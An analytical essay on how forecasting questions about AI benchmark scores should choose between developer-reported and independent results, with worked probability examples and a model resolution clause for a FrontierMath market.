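Some results also came from tests that differed from those in the original questions. The RE-Bench question concerned all seven tasks, but the result covers five. Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have beaten Gemini 3 Pro if someone had tested them. Binksmith and colleagues had promised to use the 40 original Cybench tasks, but Cotra notes that Anthropic ran only 39. Opus 4.5 solved 32 of them, which is 82%, or 80% if the missing task counts as a failure. The OSWorld maintainers had changed most of the tasks in July 2025, and about 10% of tasks depended on live web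 pages, so scores from the beginning and end of the year were not strictly comparable.

### Whether another source would have changed who forecast well

Using a different score source can make every forecast more or less accurate without changing who did best. If accuracy is the distance between forecast and result, two forecasters change places only when the midpoint between their forecasts lies between the two possible results. For SWE-bench Verified, those results were 77% and 80.9%. Most pairs of forecasters would have kept their order because the median forecast was 88%, well above both. The lower result would mainly have increased the penalty for optimists, including Jonas Vollmer of the AI Futures Project, who finished tenth out of 413 but did worst, relative to other forecasters, on this question.

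The revision of the OSWorld score from 66.3% to 72.6% was more likely to change which forecasts ranked as most accurate. The median forecast of 60% was 6.3 points from the original score, and a forecast of 75% was 8.7 points away. After the revision, the median forecast was off by 12.6 points and the 75% forecast by only 2.4. Epoch AI had described the median forecast as fairly close on OSWorld, which fits the original score better than the revised one.

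On FrontierMath, the source had more influence at the start of the survey than at the end. People who answered after the o3 announcement were given a starting score of 24%, based on OpenAI's test, but their forecasts were judged against Epoch AI's. Epoch AI's highest score for o3 is 18.7%, above the 10% or so it first measured but about five points below the survey's starting score. The median forecast made after the announcement was about ten points too high. If forecasters added a year's expected progress to the starting score, the change of source could explain up to half of that error. The median forecast from before the announcement, made without OpenAI's score, was further off, at about 30 points too low.

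The final value was also very close to a boundary on Manifold, where both the second survey market and *Top FrontierMath score in 2025?* had an answer range that began at 40%. A score of 40.7% on Epoch AI's 290 private problems is 118 correct answers, and 115 would have put the result in the range below. Run-to-run variation alone could easily account for a difference of three problems. Traders gave a result below 40% a 45% chance in one copy of the *Top FrontierMath score* market and a 1% chance in a later copy.

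The differences between sources were small compared with many forecasting errors. On Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024), the median of the first 15 forecasters was 65.7%, 25 percentage points above the result. By the time 22 people had forecast, the Metaculus estimate had fallen to 42.4%. Cotra, who finished third in the survey, overestimated nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, so lower independent scores would have made her forecasts look worse.

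Eli Lifland settled the questions, chose the scoring method and also took part as a forecaster, so he could have influenced the ranking. He explains in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that he had committed to staying anonymous on the leaderboard for this reason. Anonymity removes any benefit to his reputation from ranking well, but forecasters still had to trust his decisions.

### The 2026 question on FrontierMath Tier 4

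AI Digest's 2026 survey asks about FrontierMath Tier 4, and Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score by Dec 31* gives the rules. The question resolves to the "highest reported accuracy", but Lifland makes the final decision. If Epoch AI releases an updated version "with comparable difficulty", the question will use that version. It stays open until 31 December 2026.

The choice between a developer's score and an independent one now hardly matters, because both fall in Manifold's highest range, 90% or more. OpenAI reported 98% for GPT-6 Astra in September, and Epoch AI lists 100% as the best score of any model.

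But both scores are for the corrected test that Epoch AI released in June. If Lifland decided that its difficulty was not comparable, the best score on the old version would count instead. That appears to be 48%, by Google's AI co-mathematician, which falls in the 40–50% range. Lifland's reading of "comparable" could therefore change the result by about 50 points, far more than most gaps between developers' and evaluators' scores.

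Both readings have some support. GPT-5.5's score roughly doubled on the corrected test, so in practice that version is much easier to score well on. Yet most of the problems are the same, and correcting the faulty ones did not make the mathematics easier. Lifland's comments on the 2025 question also favour using the corrected test. He agreed when Neyman suggested that the original benchmark should count, allowing for small tweaks and corrections. It would be surprising if he returned to a version that Epoch AI has replaced.

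Traders had not expected such high scores. In a copy of the market saved after GPT-5.4's release in March, they gave a 4% chance to a score of 90% or more and a 73% chance to a score of at least 60%. But if a model could not get credit for any of the 19 faulty problems, the highest possible score on the old version was about 60%. The traders therefore probably overestimated scores on the old version and underestimated scores on its replacement.

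Metaculus handled a similar question differently. *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks before September* covered four tests and had 143 forecasters. Three parts resolved normally, at 91 for ARC-AGI-2, 87.4 for OSWorld Verified and 81.9 for the Vals Index. Metaculus annulled the Tier 4 part, so forecasts on it do not count. The test's replacement in June is a likely reason. Annulment avoids judging people on a test they had not forecast, but it also discards any accurate forecasts they made.

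Manifold's market on a score above 80% before 2027 has the opposite rule to AI Digest's and counts only the "original FrontierMath benchmark", even if Epoch AI adds new tiers or problems. The creator has confirmed that this means Tiers 1–3. Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on those tiers after the corrections. The creator could reasonably accept this score, since a correction is neither a new tier nor a new problem, but a trader who bet on no could argue that the original benchmark is the uncorrected one. Errors affected 128 of the 300 problems in the uncorrected version, so a score of 80% might be impossible on it.

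The 2026 survey defines the cost limit more precisely than the 2025 survey did. The arbiter estimates what each problem would cost a person to solve and ranks the problems from cheapest to most expensive. If the AI solves N% of them, its budget is the total cost of the cheapest N% plus, for each problem it failed to solve, the cost of the most expensive problem in that group.

Suppose four problems would cost people $500, $1,000, $4,000 and $10,000 to solve, and an AI solves any three. Its budget is $500 + $1,000 + $4,000, plus another $4,000 for the unsolved problem, or $9,500. Under the method Lifland described in 2025, it would have been $4,000 for each of the four problems, or $16,000. The new rule is stricter because it gives the AI less money for the easy problems.

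Nobody has published such a cost ranking for Tier 4, but a precise one is probably unnecessary. Epoch AI's harness stops a model after one million tokens per problem. Even at $200 per million tokens, running a model on the 41 private problems would cost at most $8,200. Epoch AI says the hardest FrontierMath problems take a specialist several days. At Lifland's earlier rate of $1,000 for three days' work, paying people to solve all 41 would cost about $41,000. A developer's own run could still exceed the limit if it used many parallel attempts.

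The rule against unfair advantages gives internet access that the human solvers did not have as an example. Epoch AI considers web search valid on FrontierMath because the problems are private and mathematicians may look up papers. Epoch AI's standard would allow GPT-5.4 Pro's use of a 2011 preprint to shorten one Tier 4 problem.

Lifland may also count a model that is released in 2026 but tested after the year ends, provided that the delay gives it no unfair advantage, such as a harness that did not exist in 2026. This helps independent evaluators, who often publish later than developers. Traders may therefore not know the final result on 31 December, even if every score published by then supports the same outcome.

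## Choosing which number a question should use

OpenAI's 32% and Epoch AI's 11% for o3-mini can both be correct, because the two runs measured different things. Anyone writing a forecasting question therefore needs to decide what the forecast is for before naming a source.

Under Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist*, moderators check whether a question is about a particular source or about the "true answer". In one of its examples, a question asking when the World Health Organization will announce the end of the COVID-19 pandemic, only the announcement matters. A question on whether 2021 will be the hottest year on record is about the climate, even if it names NASA, so other data could settle it if NASA's were missing. Metaculus assumes that a question is about the true answer unless its author stresses otherwise.

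This default is less helpful for benchmarks. Two agencies that measure a year's temperature are measuring the same quantity, but a model has no true score on SWE-bench Verified until someone specifies the harness, the reasoning effort and the number of attempts.

### Matching the score to the purpose

GPT-6 Astra has a different score on ARC-AGI-3 for each of three common purposes:

| What the forecast is for | Score to use | Astra's score |
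|---|---|---|
| The best any AI system can do | The highest credible score with any harness, within limits on cost and attempts | 99.9% |
| Which of several models is better | One evaluator's scores, with a standard harness for every model | 62.7% at maximum effort |
| What customers can get | A score for the version on sale, with features and settings that customers can choose | 96.7–99.9%, depending on effort |

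Forecasts of the best that AI can do help people judge matters such as how soon it could automate research or carry out cyberattacks. A standard harness can hide these abilities, so questions about them should accept scores from developers' own harnesses. A trader in the o3-mini dispute on Manifold argued that if better software made an unchanged model far more valuable, comparing complete systems would matter more than comparing models.

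Scores used to compare models should all come from one evaluator. Launch announcements are a poor source for such comparisons because they often put a developer's own result next to a competitor's score from a different run.

A customer needs a score for the version of a model they can buy. That excludes the scores of OpenAI's December 2024 preview of o3 and Astra's 100% on ExploitBench, which OpenAI measured with the safeguards off. Refusals should count as failures, because customers would get them too.

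The title should match the chosen purpose. "Will an AI solve 90% of these problems?" sounds like a question about the best possible system. If only standard-harness results count, "Will Epoch AI report a score of at least 90%?" is more accurate. Metaculus' checklist similarly warns against headlines that make a stronger or weaker claim than the resolution criteria.

### The case for each kind of score

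Developers' scores usually appear first, often on launch day. They are also less likely to suffer from technical faults, because developers know which settings and interfaces suit their models. They may be the only scores for models that a company uses only internally, so a question about the most capable AI, released or not, may have to use them.

Independent evaluators can apply the same settings to every model, and they usually have less of a stake in which model wins. They also publish more evidence. Epoch AI's public logs contain a model's full replies and show how the software scored each answer. ARC Prize publishes replays of ARC-AGI-3 games, so anyone can watch each move a model made.

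Developer-reported scores have the advantage of **timeliness**. If ARC Prize tests a model before its public release, it may take up to 30 days after the release to publish the results, so a model released on 15 December might have no official score until mid-January. A question with a deadline of 31 December would then miss the score unless its rules allowed extra time. If the model is already public, the 30 days start only when the evaluation ends, so the wait can be longer.

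**Coverage** is incomplete for both developer-reported and independently reproduced scores. Developers choose which tests to report, although they may report more than people expect. Many forecasters in AI Digest's 2025 survey thought companies would avoid publishing high Cybench scores because evidence of hacking ability would attract scrutiny. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, this belief probably contributed to a median forecast 20 points below the actual result, which came from Anthropic's own test.

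ARC Prize generally requires companies that sell access to models to have more than $10 million in monthly revenue before it will test their models for its verified leaderboard. It reasons that large companies face commercial pressure to build models that work well outside the benchmark. But a small startup's record score might never appear there, so a question about "any AI model" should not rely on that leaderboard alone.

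When **reproducibility** matters, independent scores are the better choice on public benchmarks, because anyone can repeat the run with the published settings. The advantage is smaller on private benchmarks. Epoch AI publishes its FrontierMath settings, but its public logs cover only the ten public problems in Tiers 1–3. Outsiders can't rerun the private problems, so they have to trust Epoch AI's result much as they would a developer's.

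**Revision** is a larger risk with independent scores, partly because evaluators keep correcting their tests. Epoch AI changed FrontierMath's version number five times between 13 November 2025 and 23 January 2026. Two of the changes were only software upgrades. The last one corrected two of the 48 Tier 4 problems, and GPT-5.2 at high effort received credit for both, which raised its score by 4.2 percentage points. By then, a question about the best score of 2025 might already have resolved.

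Developers can also drop their measures. The 2025 survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for AI persuasion. OpenAI removed the category from its safety framework that April, so the question had no result.

Developers can game a benchmark more easily than independent testers because they can rerun the test or choose the settings that give the highest score before publishing. An independent run prevents this, but it doesn't help if the model has memorised the problems. Keeping the problems private reduces that risk, whoever runs the test.

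Independent scores are the better default for comparing models or asking whether a released model has passed a threshold. Developers' scores are more useful for forecasting the limits of current AI, as long as the developer states the test conditions.

### The highest score reported by anyone

Accepting the "highest score reported by anyone" biases the result upward, because it takes the maximum of several noisy measurements. Suppose a model would score 78% on average under reasonable conditions. Five organisations test it independently, and differences in setup and luck give each result a standard error of 2 points. If the results are normally distributed, the highest will on average be 1.16 standard errors, or about 2.3 points, above 78%.

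This can greatly change the outcome of a threshold question. A single report has a 16% chance of reaching 80%. The chance that at least one of n reports does so is 1 − 0.84ⁿ:

| Number of reports | Expected excess of the highest score | Chance that the highest score reaches 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 16% |
| 2 | 1.1 points | 29% |
| 5 | 2.3 points | 58% |
| 10 | 3.1 points | 82% |

If the errors in the reports have a correlation of ρ, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.5 would reduce it from 2.3 points to 1.6. The 2 points should exclude luck in the choice of problems, because that luck affects all five evaluators equally.

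Some high scores reflect a better harness, and that improvement should count when a question is about the best possible system. But the highest reported score usually reflects both better elicitation and good luck. Choosing it also favours popular models, because a model tested by ten organisations has more chances of a lucky result than an equally good one tested by two.

Requiring a second organisation to confirm the result removes most of the bias. In the example, the chance that at least two of the five reports reach 80% is 18%, close to the 16% for a single report. The confirmation has to come from a separate run, not from news coverage of the first one.

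### A model source clause

Polymarket's *OpenAI GPT score on FrontierMath Benchmark by June 30* (2026) shows why the details matter. It opened in January with several thresholds, including 60% and 70%. Each would resolve yes if any OpenAI GPT model reached it on Tiers 1–3 by the deadline. GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April, scored 52.4%.

On 11 May, Epoch AI announced that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It released the corrected benchmark on 12 June, 18 days before the deadline. Two days later, Digital Applied (2026) gave GPT-5.5 Pro's new score as about 87%, based on a secondary leaderboard. The model scored below both thresholds on the old version and above both on the new one, and the rules did not specify which version to use.

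The rules were also unclear about sources. They excluded studies not on Epoch AI's leaderboard, but allowed "a consensus of credible reporting". When Epoch AI released the corrected benchmark, it said it would add scores for GPT Pro models "shortly", according to the posts collected in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Until it did, traders could disagree about whether the 87% on another website counted.

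Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend the "clairvoyance test", which a question passes if someone who could see the future could say definitively how it resolves. This market fails the test because someone who had foreseen both the 52.4% and the 87% in January would still not have known which number counted.

The middle column below is a sample clause written for this market. A writer could adapt it to another benchmark by changing the names, dates and limits.

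| Point to fix | Model clause | Polymarket's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Model availability | Any OpenAI GPT model that the public can use through an API or paid product by 30 June 2026. Previews and internal versions do not count. | Any OpenAI GPT model |
| Benchmark version | The private problems of FrontierMath Tiers 1–3, version 1.1.4. If Epoch AI corrects or removes more than 5% of them by the date of record, the platform annuls the question. | Tiers 1–3, no version |
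| Harness | Epoch AI's standard harness, with its limit of one million tokens per problem. | Not stated |
| Reasoning effort | The highest setting that customers can select, even if a lower setting scores better. | Not stated |
| Attempts | One attempt per problem. If Epoch AI publishes several runs at the same settings, their average counts. | Not stated |
| Date of record | The score on Epoch AI's results page at noon UTC on 30 July 2026. | A model must reach the score by 30 June; no date for publication |
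| Fallback sources | If the page has no score for an eligible model: first, another Epoch AI publication; second, OpenAI's own score under the conditions above. A fallback never replaces an available score. | A consensus of credible reporting |
| Later corrections | Corrections count until the date of record. Later ones do not, even if they would change the outcome. | Not stated |

Under this clause, the platform would have annulled the market, because Epoch AI corrected or removed 128 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1–3. Annulment discards accurate forecasts, but the alternatives seem worse. Using only the old version would have penalised people who expected progress, because Epoch AI had stopped updating those scores in May, while using the new version would have rewarded them for a change in the test.

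A Manifold market on the top FrontierMath score of 2025 had a more flexible rule. If Epoch AI significantly modified the benchmark, the market would use "the most comparable version". This avoids annulment, but someone has to decide which version is most comparable.

The extra month before the date of record gives Epoch AI time to test models released just before the deadline. A month is also ARC Prize's limit for models it tests before release, although Epoch AI has not promised to meet such a limit. In AI Digest's 2026 survey, the arbiter instead decides whether to include late tests, which is more flexible but makes the result harder to forecast.

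Question writers should order the fallback sources for a benchmark score carefully and state when each applies, because a fallback score may come from a different run under different conditions. An older guide, Metaculus' *Question Template*, gives an example about US unemployment claims in which the main source is the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the fallback is a New York Times article. That fallback works because the newspaper would probably be reporting the same official figure.

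FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* similarly advises naming the document or announcement that would prove an event. But a named page can still change. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What will the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index score for OpenAI's highest scoring* (2025) named the index and the date, 31 December 2025. When the question opened in May, OpenAI's best model, o4-mini, scored 70.

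Artificial Analysis later replaced three of the tests. The much newer GPT-5.2 led version 4.0 of the index with a score of only 51, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks to harder business*. An administrator voided the question and a matching one about DeepSeek without giving a reason on the question pages, though a change of scale would have justified the decision.

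Specifying a version of the index might not have kept these questions answerable, because an evaluator may stop testing new models on old versions. A safer question would have been whether OpenAI's best model would score higher than DeepSeek's on whichever version was current. New tests can still reverse a ranking, but a general fall in scores would not change the answer.

A question with a detailed clause can still be easy to resolve. Metaculus usually rejects questions that would take an administrator more than about 15 minutes to settle, and it suggests moving complicated details into the fine print. Someone could check most of the model clause from a few web pages. AI Digest's limit on computing costs would take much longer to check because it requires an estimate of what people would charge to solve each problem.

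No clause covers every case, so the rules should also specify who makes the final decision. According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2024), the Initiative's questions often cite an authoritative data source, but its team has sole discretion over the answer.

### Forecasting when the source is unclear

Forecasters often have to work with rules that leave the source open. The probability of yes is then a weighted average:

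P(yes) = Σ P(source i decides) × P(source i's score reaches the threshold, if it decides)

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance that the developer's score will decide the question and a 60% chance that an independent score will. The developer's score has a 90% chance of reaching the threshold and the independent one has a 25% chance. These figures are invented. The probability of yes is

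0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.51

The 51% reflects uncertainty about both the rules and the model. If the forecaster learned which source would decide the question, the forecast would move to 90% or 25%. That knowledge would reduce the expected Brier score from about 0.25 to 0.15, so asking the person who will settle the question which source they will use may be more useful than further research on the model. The RAND Forecasting Initiative has a form for such requests.

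The weighted average applies only if the question will resolve on one source's score. If the highest score from either source counts, the probability of yes is at least 90%, because the developer's score alone could be enough. If both sources' scores have to reach the threshold, the probability is at most 25%.

The same method works when the benchmark version is unclear. In mid-May 2026, traders on Polymarket's June market gave a 66% chance to a score of 60% and a 25% chance to a score of 70%. Epoch AI had already announced that about a third of the problems seemed faulty. If models could get no credit for those, the maximum score on the old version was about 67%, so a score of 70% would almost certainly require the corrected version.

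GPT-5.5 Pro's 52.4% would then correspond to about 79% of the sound problems (52.4/0.667). It would probably pass 70% on the corrected version if the repaired problems were about as difficult as the others. A forecaster who put that probability at 85%, and gave a 50% chance that the new version would arrive in time and count, would have estimated

0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.43

This is well above the market's 25%. With the same 85%, the market price implied only about a 29% chance that the corrected version would count. Traders may have had good reason to expect a delay, since Epoch AI had not given a release date.

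Polymarket's market on a 90% score before 2027 has a similar problem with tiers. The rules listed on Struct's *AI model scores ≥ 90% on FrontierMath Benchmark before 2027* refer only to the "FrontierMath Exam", without specifying a tier. OpenAI reported 89% on Tiers 1–3 for GPT-5.6 Sol in July, and Astra passed 90% on Tier 4 in September. If there is a 70% chance that a Tier 4 score is enough, and otherwise a 50% chance of a qualifying score on Tiers 1–3, the probability of yes is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 85%.

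### Waiting for an independent score near the deadline

Suppose a question requires an independent score of at least 80%, and a developer has just reported 82% for a new model. The model will reach the threshold only if its independent score is no more than two percentage points below the reported one.

The chance of that depends on the benchmark. If the gap averages 1.5 points, roughly as it did on GPQA Diamond, and has a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the probability is 58%. With the average gap of 5.5 points found on SWE-bench Verified and the same standard deviation, it is 8%. The standard deviation is a guess, but the same announcement should lead to very different forecasts on the two tests.

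The evaluator also has to publish in time. In a simple model, the probability of publication within d days is 1 − e^(−d/m), where m is the average delay. The table uses an average delay of 30 days and the 58% from the GPQA Diamond example, and it assumes that no other AI model could reach the threshold.

| Days until the deadline | Chance of an independent score in time | P(yes), independent score only | P(yes), with 30 extra days for testing | P(yes), developer's score as fallback |
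|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 86% | 50% | 55% | 64% |
| 21 | 50% | 29% | 47% | 79% |
| 7 | 21% | 12% | 41% | 91% |

A week before the deadline, the forecast is 12% if only an independent score counts and 91% if the developer's score is the fallback. Delays in independent testing therefore lower the probability under the first rule and raise it under the second. The extra month for testing makes the outcome depend much more on the model and less on the evaluator's schedule.

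The actual delay depends on the evaluator and the model. A prominent model may get a score on launch day if the evaluator had early access, while API failures can delay another model's score by weeks. Forecasters should also update their estimates as time passes. If the evaluator has published nothing two weeks after launch, less time remains and there may be a technical problem. ARC Prize's 30-day limit makes the risk easier to estimate only for models that it tests before release. Its policy sets no deadline for finishing the evaluation of a model already on sale.
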